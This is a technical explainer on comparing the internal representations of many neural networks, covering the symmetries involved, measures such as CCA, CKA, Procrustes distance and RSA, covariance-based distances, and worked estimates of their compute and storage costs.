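# Comparing the internal representations of many neural networks cheaply

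## What is compared, and where the cost comes from

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. Two networks can produce the same outputs with different activations, so researchers compare both. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than thirty measures for these comparisons. Researchers have used them to follow how a network learns, to study the effects of width and depth, and to check whether a small network trained to copy a large one has succeeded.

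Nearly all of these measures take the activations of two models and return one number. Comparing two models takes a single calculation, but comparing a hundred models, or a hundred checkpoints (copies of one model's weights saved at successive points in training), takes thousands or millions. The large number of calculations accounts for most of the compute required.

### Recording a representation

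A layer's representation is a table X with n rows and d columns. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds the activations of one unit (one coordinate of the layer's activation vector). Each layer has its own table, so a model with 24 layers has 24 tables. Every model has to receive the same n inputs in the same order, because the comparison assumes that matching rows describe the same input. The columns don't have to correspond, and many measures accept tables with different numbers of columns.

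A language model produces one activation vector per token (a word or piece of a word), so an input of 100 tokens yields 100 vectors, but the table has only one row per input. The usual solutions are to average the vectors, keep only the last one, or take the largest value of each unit across the tokens. Inputs of unequal length are usually padded with filler tokens to make them the same length, and the average has to leave those out.

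The method used to reduce a text's token vectors to a single vector affects results. In a study of company disclosures, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) measured how closely a language model's arrangement of 1,024 image captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the images. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did no better than taking a single token near its end. They attribute this to early tokens' vectors, which contain no information about the text that follows and so dilute the average. Averaging over text the model then generated helped, scoring 0.410 against 0.184 for the prompt. But generating that text takes more compute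 with every token, and two models will generally write different text.

Each token can also be treated as a separate row. This keeps the most detail but multiplies n by the number of tokens per input, and it works only where both models split the text in the same places. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that when one model reads different languages, token-by-token comparison is very sensitive to mismatched tokens, and that averaging avoids the problem. Two models with different tokenizers should have the same problem. A partial solution is to take each row from the last token of a chosen word, as in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), where each model uses its own tokenizer.

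Image models also require a choice about how to handle positions. A convolutional layer with 256 channels on a 14 by 14 grid produces 50,176 numbers per image. Flattening the grid keeps them all as columns, averaging over positions leaves 256 columns, and treating positions as rows multiplies the number of rows, n, by 196.

### Why the columns do not line up

The order of units within a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer receives the same sum with its terms in a different order. So when two networks start training from different random weights, there is no reason to expect similar units in the same positions. *Convergent Learning* (2015) was an early attempt to find a reordering that would match the units of one trained network to those of another.

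Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow even more freedom. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads and adds its output to. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate this vector by any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get exactly the same outputs. A single coordinate of the residual stream therefore need not mean anything on its own. The proof works because RMSNorm, the normalisation step between layers, divides a vector by its length, which rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm can be rewritten in the same form.

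A measure is invariant to a change if applying that change to either representation leaves the score the same. The table below shows the responses of two units to four inputs, and how several changes affect those responses.

| Input | Original | Units swapped | Rotated by 45° | All values tripled | Unit 1 halved, unit 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0.71, 2.12) | (6, 3) | (1, 2) |
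| dog | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (2.12, 0.71) | (6, −3) | (1, −2) |
| car | (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | (−2.12, −0.71) | (−6, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| bus | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−0.71, −2.12) | (−6, −3) | (−1, −2) |
| Distance cat–dog | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Distance cat–car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 |

Swapping the units is a permutation, which leaves every distance between inputs unchanged. The rotation also preserves these distances, although neither unit then separates animals from vehicles as cleanly as unit 1 did. Tripling every value is isotropic scaling, which stretches all distances equally. The last column shows an invertible linear map, which multiplies the values by a matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. This one changes the relative distances, and the nearest neighbour of "cat" is now "car". A measure invariant to all invertible linear maps must score the first and last columns as identical.

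The main dispute about invariance has been whether a measure should ignore all invertible linear maps. The case in favour is that a following linear layer could undo any such map, so the network would work just as well. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) raises two objections. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure with this invariance gives the same score to every representation of full rank, whatever the networks have learned. This would happen with a layer of 4,096 units measured on 4,000 inputs. Second, training is sensitive to scale. Networks with different random starts develop similar large directions of variation, which such a measure discards. The paper recommends invariance to rotation and isotropic scaling only, and its argument is persuasive for most purposes.

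A measure of the recommended kind can still report a difference between two networks that compute the same function. With the common ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, multiplying a single unit's activation by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains. The last column of the table could be such a change, and the measure would report it as a difference.

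A symmetry argument shows only that the coordinates could be arbitrary, and training may still favour some of them. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter transformer, and its loss barely changed. Yet in a typical layer of the unrotated model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which random directions would not produce. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports this explanation, since a variant of Adam that does the rescaling in rotated coordinates almost eliminated the extreme values.

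Separately trained networks seem to settle only partly on the same coordinates. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that even wide networks do not converge on a unique set of coordinates, while *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the coordinates of different image networks agree more often than expected by chance. These findings are compatible. A rotation-invariant measure therefore discards some real information about individual units, which is acceptable when studying how a layer arranges its inputs but a problem when studying particular neurons.

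For transformers, there is some evidence that rotation matters in practice. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned separately trained models by rotating the residual stream and matching feed-forward units and attention heads. They could then average the weights of the two models with little or no loss of performance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) goes further and proposes that transformers of one architecture differ only by a rotation of the residual stream. Its evidence only covers models of up to 70 million parameters, so this remains a conjecture for large models.

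### Covariance and Gram matrices

Before comparing two tables, most methods subtract each column's mean so that a constant offset in a unit does not count as a difference. Let X and Y be the centred tables of two models on the same n inputs. Almost every method uses some of the same few products of these tables.

The feature covariance of one model, XᵀX/(n − 1), is a d by d table showing how its units vary together across inputs. The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, is an n by n table containing the inner product of the activation vectors for each pair of inputs. A large positive entry means that the layer responds to the two inputs similarly. The cross-covariance, XᵀY/(n − 1), shows how each unit of the first model varies with each unit of the second.

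Rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged but generally changes the entries of the feature covariance. In the example above, the row of the Gram matrix for "cat" is 5, 3, −3, −5 both before and after the 45° rotation. The feature covariance (before division by n − 1) has rows (16, 0) and (0, 4) in the original and rows (10, 6) and (6, 10) after the rotation, though its eigenvalues are 16 and 4 in both cases. One can therefore compare two models' Gram matrices entry by entry, but comparing their feature covariances requires accounting for rotation.

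Kornblith and colleagues give an identity that connects the tables:

sum over all input pairs of (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ(YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = ‖XᵀY‖²

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY. For the original and rotated versions of the example both sides equal 272. The identity is the basis of centred kernel alignment (CKA), the most widely used of the standard measures, and it means that one can reach the same number through a table of n² entries or a table of d². The routes differ in another respect. A Gram matrix needs only one model's activations, so one can compute it once and keep it, while a cross-covariance needs both models' activations together and has to be computed again for every pair.

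### Two senses of "pairwise"

The literature uses "pairwise" for two separate things. Kornblith and colleagues measure the similarity between every pair of inputs within one representation, which gives about n² values for n inputs. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), the "full pairwise distance matrix" has an entry for each pair of trained networks. Comparing T representations requires T(T − 1)/2 such entries, a number that grows as T².

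Using fewer inputs, or sampling pairs of inputs, reduces the n² term but not the number of model comparisons. Reducing each representation to a signature, a short vector computed once, shrinks the T² term instead. The heavy computation then grows only in proportion to T, and each pair requires only a comparison of two short vectors. Either approach can still be slow if the term it doesn't reduce is large.

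### The bill for 100 models

A study might compare 100 language models of 7 billion parameters each, saving the activations of 24 layers from every model. Each layer has 4,096 units, and the test set has 10,000 inputs of 100 tokens, with activations averaged over tokens to give one row per input. That makes 2,400 representations and 2,878,800 pairs. At 16 bits per number, each representation takes up about 82 MB and the whole collection about 197 GB. Keeping one row per token instead would increase the total to nearly 20 TB.

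The first step is to run the models. Ashkboos and colleagues describe a transformer's forward pass (one run from input to output) as a chain of multiplications by weight matrices, with steps in between that take less computation. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out the attention scores, which add little at 100 tokens. Each input then takes 1.4 × 10¹² operations, each model 1.4 × 10¹⁶, and all 100 models 1.4 × 10¹⁸. Saving 24 layers takes no more computation than saving one, because a single pass produces them all.

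Dividing that total by the number of pairs gives a break-even point of about 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations per pair. A measure that needs more than this makes comparison the larger bill. Forming one cross-covariance takes 2nd², or about 3.4 × 10¹¹, so in this example the two bills are of similar size. The balance shifts quickly with the number of models and with how many layers one chooses to compare:

| Case | Pairs | Running the models | Forming a cross-covariance for every pair |
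|---|---|---|---|
| 10 models, all layers against all | 28,680 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 9.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 models, matching layers only | 118,800 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 models, all layers against all | 2,878,800 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 9.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 models, all layers against all | 287,988,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ |

With ten models, a faster measure would save almost no compute, because running the models takes about fifteen times as much as comparing them. But comparison takes seven times as much compute as running the models when there are a thousand. Comparison also takes a larger share when the models are smaller. At 1 billion parameters and the same width, comparing 100 models would take nearly five times as much compute as their forward passes. If the activations are already on disk, only the comparison remains to be computed.

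Operation counts also understate the time the comparison step takes, because they leave out data movement. In the 100-model case, a simple loop that reads both tables from disk for every pair would move about 470 TB. Loading the tables in blocks and reusing each block greatly reduces this, but the collection is too large for the memory of most single machines. A method that must bring two full tables together 2.9 million times can spend longer moving data than doing arithmetic.

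## The standard pairwise measures and what each costs

The four-input example above is small enough to score by hand. Halving unit 1 and doubling unit 2 applies an invertible linear map to the original table, and the standard measures' scores for the original and rescaled tables range from 0 to 1. The scores differ because each measure ignores a different set of changes, and that set also determines much of the computation the measure needs.

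The operation counts below include only multiplications, so they are half those in the earlier total for 100 models, which also counted an addition for each multiplication. As before, X and Y are centred tables, n is the number of inputs (10,000), d is the number of units (4,096), and the 2,400 representations make 2,878,800 pairs.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one model's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower layer has no directions left. The output is a list of correlations between 0 and 1, and most studies report their mean or the mean of their squares.

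A QR decomposition replaces the columns of X with perpendicular unit-length columns, Q_X, that span the same space, and another does the same for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of the d by d matrix Q_XᵀQ_Y (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its own perpendicular axes), as Kornblith and colleagues set out. Each representation needs only one QR decomposition, which takes about 2nd² multiplications. Each pair needs the product Q_XᵀQ_Y, which takes nd² multiplications, or 1.7 × 10¹¹. The mean correlation also requires a singular value decomposition of this product, which takes a small multiple of d³ multiplications (d³ is 6.9 × 10¹⁰). The mean squared correlation can be computed without it, because the squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries.

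The CCA score depends only on the space that the columns span, so no invertible linear map can change it. In the small example both correlations are exactly 1, so CCA scores the two tables as identical. But a direction that is almost all noise counts as much as the direction with the most variance. Two variants are meant to fix this.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each table to its leading principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. It keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 per cent, and applies CCA to them. If it keeps k components, comparing a pair takes about nk² multiplications. With k = 500 that is 2.5 × 10⁹, about 67 times fewer than plain CCA. Rotation and isotropic scaling don't change the score, but other linear maps can change which components are kept.

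The threshold can change the score greatly. At 99 per cent, both components of the small example remain in both tables, and the score is 1. At 75 per cent, only one remains in each table (unit 1 in the original and unit 2 in the rescaled version), and the score is 0.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but takes a weighted mean of the correlations. Each direction's weight is the sum, over all units of X, of the absolute inner product between that unit's activations and the direction, so directions that account for more of X get more weight. The weights come from only one model, so swapping the models can change the score. Rotating X can also change it, because rotation alters a sum of absolute values. Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the units, but this looks like a mistake, since a sum over all units is the same in any order.

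Kornblith and colleagues show that if you square both the inner products and the correlations, PWCCA becomes the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. In the tests of *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), PWCCA performed far better than either plain mean. It also takes the most computation of the measures here, because each pair requires singular vectors as well as singular values, plus another d by d product for the weights.

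### Why full linear invariance fails on wide layers

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Let X and Y be n by d tables of rank n, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. If d equals n, both tables are square and invertible, so the matrix A = X⁻¹Y exists and XA = Y. If d is larger than n, we can make both tables square and invertible by adding d − n rows perpendicular to the existing ones, and the same construction gives an A with XA = Y.

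So an invertible linear map turns any such X into any such Y. A measure s that ignores these maps must therefore satisfy

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for every third representation Z.

Centring lowers the threshold by one, because the entries of a centred column sum to zero and so the rank cannot exceed n − 1. Any two centred tables of that rank span the same space, so every canonical correlation between them is 1, and so is PWCCA, which is an average of those correlations. The convolutional layer described earlier has 50,176 columns when flattened, so comparing two such layers by CCA would take more images than the 50,000 in the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection.

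The running example is on the safe side of the threshold, but CCA overstates similarity well before that point. Suppose both tables contain independent random noise. Each table's columns span a random d-dimensional subspace of an (n − 1)-dimensional space, and projecting a vector onto such a subspace preserves on average d/(n − 1) of its squared length. The mean squared correlation between the two tables is therefore about 4,096/9,999, or 0.41. Reducing it to 0.04 would take 100,000 inputs. With the original 10,000 inputs, cutting both tables to 500 components, as SVCCA might, reduces it to 0.05.

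### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance allows only a rotation or reflection before it counts what is left as difference. It is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, and the largest value that its trace can reach is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Therefore

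distance² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

and there is no need to construct the best rotation itself, as *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) points out. In the small example both tables have a squared norm of 20 and the singular values are 8 and 8, so the squared distance is 20 + 20 − 32 = 8.

Unlike the CCA scores, the orthogonal Procrustes distance is a metric, so it suits methods that need true distances between models. It also equals the Bures distance between the two Gram matrices. Isotropic scaling changes it, so many studies first divide each activation matrix by its norm. Klabunde and colleagues note that the choice of whether to normalize strongly affects how the measure performs in published tests. They also show that the distance between two random representations rises with their dimension, so distances between narrow layers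 are not directly comparable to those between wide ones.

A rotation requires tables of equal width, although the singular-value formula also works when the widths differ. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) instead projects both systems to the same number of dimensions, which cannot exceed the number of inputs minus one. It treats the number of dimensions as an analytical choice, which seems wise because the projection discards more of some models than of others.

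Each pair takes nd² multiplications to compute XᵀY and a small multiple of d³ to find its singular values, for a total of at least 2.4 × 10¹¹ in the running example. Storing Gram matrices would not help, because getting the same singular values from them requires decomposing an n by n table, which takes about n³ multiplications, or 10¹².

### Linear CKA by two routes

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) treats each model's centred Gram matrix as one long list of n² numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists. With K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, the numerator of this cosine is the sum over all input pairs of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ. The identity given earlier turns this sum into ‖XᵀY‖². It follows from the symmetry of K and L, which makes the sum the trace of their product:

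sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖XᵀY‖²

The middle step moves the last factor to the front, which never changes a trace. The final step holds because YᵀXXᵀY is the table XᵀY multiplied by its own transpose, and the trace of such a product is the sum of the squared entries. Applying the same identity to each model on its own gives the denominator:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The small example scores 128/272, or 0.47. Rotation and isotropic scaling don't change the score. It lies between 0 and 1 but is not a metric. The basic estimator needs a bias correction when there are few inputs.

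Both sides of the identity give the same number, but computing it for all pairs takes about 380 times fewer multiplications by the Gram route than by the cross-covariance route. The cross-covariance route takes nd², or about 1.7 × 10¹¹, multiplications for each pair, and about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ for all pairs. The Gram route first takes n²d, or 4.1 × 10¹¹, to build each representation's matrix, and 9.8 × 10¹⁴ to build all 2,400. Each pair then takes n², or 10⁸, and all pairs together take 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The Gram route's total is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵, or about 0.2 per cent of the multiplications needed to run the models.

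Storing the Gram matrices takes a lot of memory. At 32 bits per number, a Gram matrix for 10,000 inputs occupies 400 MB, so the full set occupies 960 GB, nearly five times the space of the 16-bit activations. A simple loop that loads two of these matrices for every pair would move 2.3 million GB, which could easily take as much time as the reduced arithmetic saves.

A program can avoid storing the full matrices because the numerator is a sum over entries. It can compute the first 1,000 rows of every representation's Gram matrix (40 MB each, 96 GB altogether), add their products to a 2,400 by 2,400 table of running totals, discard the rows and move on to the next 1,000. Ten passes give exact scores for all pairs, but the program has to read the activations each time, about 2 TB in total.

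For 2,400 representations of this width, the Gram route needs fewer multiplications than the cross-covariance route up to about 3.8 million inputs, including those used to build the matrices. For a single pair the break-even point is about 6,000 inputs, so the cross-covariance is the better choice for comparing only two of the layers in the example. Memory often rules out the Gram route at smaller input counts. With one row per token, the example has a million rows, and a single Gram matrix would take up 4 TB. A cross-covariance takes up 67 MB however many rows there are.

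The same method speeds up mean squared CCA, which is, up to a constant, CKA applied to Q_X and Q_Y instead of X and Y. Storing Q_XQ_Xᵀ for each representation reduces the computation to n² operations per pair, and to about 2 × 10¹⁵ in total for the example. This doesn't work for the plain mean of the correlations, which requires the singular values themselves.

Kornblith and colleagues write both CKA and mean squared CCA as sums over pairs of principal directions, one from each model, where each term is the squared inner product of the two directions. Mean squared CCA weights all terms equally, while CKA weights each term by the product of the variances along its two directions. If a direction has a tenth of the leading direction's variance in both models, agreement along it counts for a hundredth as much as agreement along the leading direction. Adding a constant κ to each variance λ gives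 intermediate weights of λ/(λ + κ), which reproduce CCA at κ = 0 and, after normalisation, approach CKA as κ grows. Kornblith and colleagues advise against this for exploratory work because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation.

Procrustes distance puts less emphasis than CKA on the largest directions. It adds up the singular values of XᵀY, while CKA adds up their squares, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes. A singular value of 10 therefore contributes 10 times as much as a singular value of 1 to Procrustes, and 100 times as much to CKA. *Contravariance Theory* also proves that if CKA is close to 1, the Procrustes error at the best scale must be small. But a low CKA may only mean that the models give different amounts of variance to the same information. For some pairs of representations, a regularised linear regression predicts one perfectly from the other while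 their CKA approaches zero.

### Kernel CKA

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two activation vectors. The simplest is the inner product, and the usual alternative in CKA is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the two vectors move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, so a small σ makes the CKA score depend mainly on close neighbours.

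Rotation leaves RBF CKA unchanged because it preserves distances. Isotropic scaling leaves it unchanged only if the bandwidth σ scales with the data, so Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. In most of their experiments, RBF and linear kernels gave similar results, but setting σ to 0.2 times the median was noticeably worse for matching layers than using larger values.

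The d by d shortcut works only for inner products. An RBF kernel needs an n by n table, which takes n²d operations to build, plus n² exponentials and the subtraction of row and column means. Each pair then takes n² operations, as before. When T is large, this is no worse than linear CKA with stored Gram matrices. When n is large, no exact method avoids the memory requirement.

### Representational similarity analysis

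Neuroscientists devised representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain recordings, where nobody can match one subject's neurons to another's. RSA first fills an n by n table for each system with the similarity or distance between its responses to every pair of n inputs. It then correlates the entries below the diagonal of the two tables. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Kriegeskorte and colleagues' original version uses Pearson correlation for the first step and Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks, for the second.

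The function used to fill the table determines which transformations leave the result unchanged. Rotation has no effect on Euclidean distances, but it generally changes Pearson correlations, because Pearson correlation subtracts the average over a vector's units and rotation changes that average. This makes the original version a questionable choice for the residual stream of a transformer, where the coordinates may be arbitrary. On the small example, Euclidean distances with Spearman correlation give 0.5.

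RSA and CKA have separate histories but are closely related, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) cites recent work that proves them equivalent under certain conditions. For example, linear CKA is exactly the cosine between two tables of squared distances after subtracting each table's row and column means. This is because the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the matrix of inner products between representations, and the subtraction removes the first two terms.

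Building a table takes n²d multiplications. Each comparison takes about n²/2, because it uses only the entries below the diagonal, which are 50 million of the 100 million. Stored at 32 bits, those 50 million entries take up 200 MB. Spearman correlation also requires sorting them. Sorting both tables afresh for every pair takes 5.8 million sorts in the running example, and storing the ranks reduces that to 2,400.

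The quadratic growth in n limits how many inputs people use. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) cut the test sets of two graph data sets to 10,000 inputs "for computational reasons".

### Mutual nearest neighbours

Neighbourhood measures discard most of the n by n table. For each input, they list the inputs with the most similar activation vectors in each model, say the top ten, and count how many appear in both models' lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the fraction of neighbours shared, averaged over all inputs. The Jaccard version that Klabunde and colleagues describe instead divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs on the two lists, so an input with five shared neighbours out of ten scores 0.33 rather than 0.5.

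In the small example, each of the four inputs has a different nearest neighbour in the second table, as "cat" did above. The score with one neighbour per input is therefore 0, even though the two tables are identical under CCA.

Similarity here usually means the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, which rotation and isotropic scaling preserve. Klabunde and colleagues point out that in language models such as BERT, an early transformer, a few units often have a much higher mean and variance than the rest, and these can dominate every cosine. Rescaling each unit to zero mean and unit variance removes the problem, but the score is then no longer invariant to rotation because each unit is rescaled separately.

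Finding the neighbours exactly takes n²d multiplications per representation, the same as building a Gram matrix, but storing them takes much less memory. Ten neighbours for each of 10,000 inputs take up 400 KB, a thousandth of the size of a Gram matrix. Comparing the sorted lists of two representations takes at most about 200,000 steps. The lists for all 2,400 representations fit into less than 1 GB, and nearly all the computation goes into building them.

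The lists omit everything beyond the tenth neighbour, so two models could arrange their broad categories quite differently and still score well, provided that each small group of inputs stays together. The score also depends on the number of neighbours counted and the number of inputs. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 per cent of their neighbours here, but about 1 per cent with 1,000 inputs.

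### The costs side by side

The table gives only leading terms and counts a singular value decomposition as d³, which is somewhat low. Values are stored at 32 bits, so a table of activations takes 164 MB. SVCCA keeps k = 500 components, and each neighbour list has ten entries.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Once per representation | Per pair | Stored per representation | Total for the example |
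|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared | All invertible linear maps | 2nd² | nd² | 164 MB | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| CCA, mean | All invertible linear maps | 2nd² | nd² + d³ | 164 MB | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| SVCCA | Rotation, isotropic scaling | nd² + d³ | nk² + k³ | 20 MB | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| PWCCA | Unit order, isotropic scaling | 2nd² | nd² + 2d³ | 231 MB | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation | – | nd² + d³ | 164 MB | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ |
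| Linear CKA, cross-covariance | Rotation, isotropic scaling | nd² | nd² | 164 MB | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Linear CKA, stored Gram matrices | Rotation, isotropic scaling | n²d | n² | 400 MB | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| RBF CKA | Rotation; isotropic scaling if σ follows the data | n²d | n² | 400 MB | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| RSA | Depends on the similarity function | n²d, plus sorting | n²/2 | 200 MB | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Rotation, isotropic scaling | n²d | about 20n steps | 0.4 MB | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ |

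Several free packages implement these measures. The ReSi code of Klabunde and colleagues covers 24 measures, among them SVCCA, PWCCA, Procrustes distance, CKA, RSA and the Jaccard version of the neighbour score, but not the two plain CCA means. *Measures of Representational Similarity Across Models* (Kisung You, 2025) documents repsim, an R package with a C++ core for speed. It takes a list of tables and returns the full matrix of scores for CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA, CKA and linear regression, but offers no Procrustes distance, RSA or neighbour measure. Its CKA function uses the RBF kernel and the basic estimator by default, so users who want linear CKA have to select it. R also stores numbers at 64 bits, so the 2,400 tables of the running example would fill 786 GB of memory before the first comparison. The Python counterpart, *repsim (Python)* on PyPI, has its own C++ core. The only prebuilt file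 for version 0.1.5 is for Macs with Apple processors and Python 3.12, so users of other systems have to compile the package themselves.

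## Measures built on covariance

Storing Gram matrices reduces the computation needed for each comparison, but each matrix has n² entries and would fill 4 TB with one row per token. A feature covariance has d² entries regardless of the number of inputs, which is 67 MB at 32 bits per entry for the 4,096-unit layers of the running example. Distances between feature covariances are therefore often an easy way to compare checkpoints of one model. Between separately trained models, these distances depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and removing that dependence brings back much of the computation.

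### Building the covariance batch by batch

The feature covariance is a sum over inputs. If xᵢ is the activation vector for input i and μ is the mean vector, then

(n − 1) × covariance = (sum over i of xᵢxᵢᵀ) − nμμᵀ

A program can run the model on a batch of inputs, add the batch's products to a d by d running total, add its vectors to a running sum, and discard the activations. The final step, subtracting the product of the means from the mean product, loses precision when a unit's mean is much larger than its spread, as with the few dominant units of some language models. A unit with a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 1 has a mean square of 1,000,001, so the variance affects only the last of the roughly seven digits that a 32-bit number holds. Keeping the totals at 64 bits helps, as does subtracting the first batch's mean from every vector, which doesn't change the covariance.

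Computing a covariance takes nd² multiplications, the same as a cross-covariance, but there is only one to compute for each representation, rather than one for each pair. For all 2,400 representations, the total is 4.0 × 10¹⁴ multiplications with one row per input and 4.0 × 10¹⁶ with one row per token. The larger total is still only about 6 per cent of the multiplications needed to run the models.

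How much storage the covariance saves depends on n. A covariance is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, and the 2,400 halves take up 81 GB. The activations take up 197 GB with one row per input and nearly 20 TB with one row per token. At these precisions, half a covariance takes less space than the activations whenever n exceeds d.

Extra inputs also make the covariance more accurate. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, note that the covariance converges to a fixed matrix as the number of inputs grows. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate is still inaccurate. If the 4,096 units were uncorrelated and each had a variance of 1, every true eigenvalue would be 1, but the estimates would range from about 0.13 to 2.7. A million independent inputs would narrow the range to between 0.88 and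 1.13. A million tokens would narrow it less, because tokens from the same text are not independent.

The covariance doesn't record which input produced which response. In the four-input example, swapping the responses to "cat" and "car" only reorders the terms of the sum, so the covariance stays the same. Two checkpoints with identical feature covariances can therefore still arrange their inputs differently. But their covariances can be compared using different inputs for each checkpoint, as long as both sets come from the same source.

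### When two covariances share coordinates

Subtracting one feature covariance from another assumes that unit 7 of one model corresponds to unit 7 of the other. This usually holds for checkpoints of a single training run, and for a model and its fine-tuned copy, because training changes the weights gradually from a common starting point. The layers of one transformer also share coordinates if the activations are recorded from the residual stream. The assumption doesn't hold for separately trained networks, whose units have no common order.

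The costs below therefore assume that the 2,400 representations come from 24 layers of 100 checkpoints of one model.

### Four distances

Let A and B be two feature covariances. The Frobenius distance, ‖A − B‖, is the Euclidean distance between them as lists of d² numbers. Units with large variances dominate this distance. A rise in variance from 100 to 110 counts ten times as much as a rise from 1 to 2, although the second is proportionally larger.

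The log-Euclidean distance, ‖log A − log B‖, uses the matrix logarithm, which keeps the eigenvectors of a matrix and replaces each eigenvalue with its natural logarithm. Doubling the variance along an eigenvector therefore moves a matrix the same distance whether the variance was 1 or 100.

The affine-invariant distance also works with logarithms, but of ratios between the two covariances:

distance = √(sum of log² σᵢ)

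where the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B. Shahbazi, Shirali and colleagues (2020), in *Using distance on the Riemannian manifold to compare representations*, derive it in two steps. They define the distance from the identity matrix I to any other matrix as the norm of that matrix's logarithm. They then require that applying one invertible linear map M to both systems leaves the distance unchanged, so that MAMᵀ and MBMᵀ are as far apart as A and B. Choosing M = A^(−1/2) turns A into I and B into A^(−1/2)BA^(−1/2), which has the same eigenvalues as A⁻¹B, and the formula follows. For a single unit with variances a and b, the distance is |log b − log a|.

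The squared Bures distance is

tr A + tr B − 2 tr (A^(1/2)BA^(1/2))^(1/2)

Harvey and colleagues describe it as the cost of transporting one normal distribution onto another, where the two have mean zero and covariances A and B. (The Fréchet distance, a common score for generated images, adds a term for the difference in means.) The last trace equals the sum of the singular values of A^(1/2)B^(1/2), which is easier to compute if the square roots are already on disk.

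| Distance | Once per representation | Per pair | Total for the example | Euclidean after one transformation per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | nd² | d² | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | Yes, with no transformation |
| Log-Euclidean | nd² + 2d³ | d² | 7.8 × 10¹⁴ | Yes, after the matrix logarithm |
| Affine-invariant | nd² + 3d³ | 2d³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | No |
| Bures | nd² + 2d³ | 2d³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | No |

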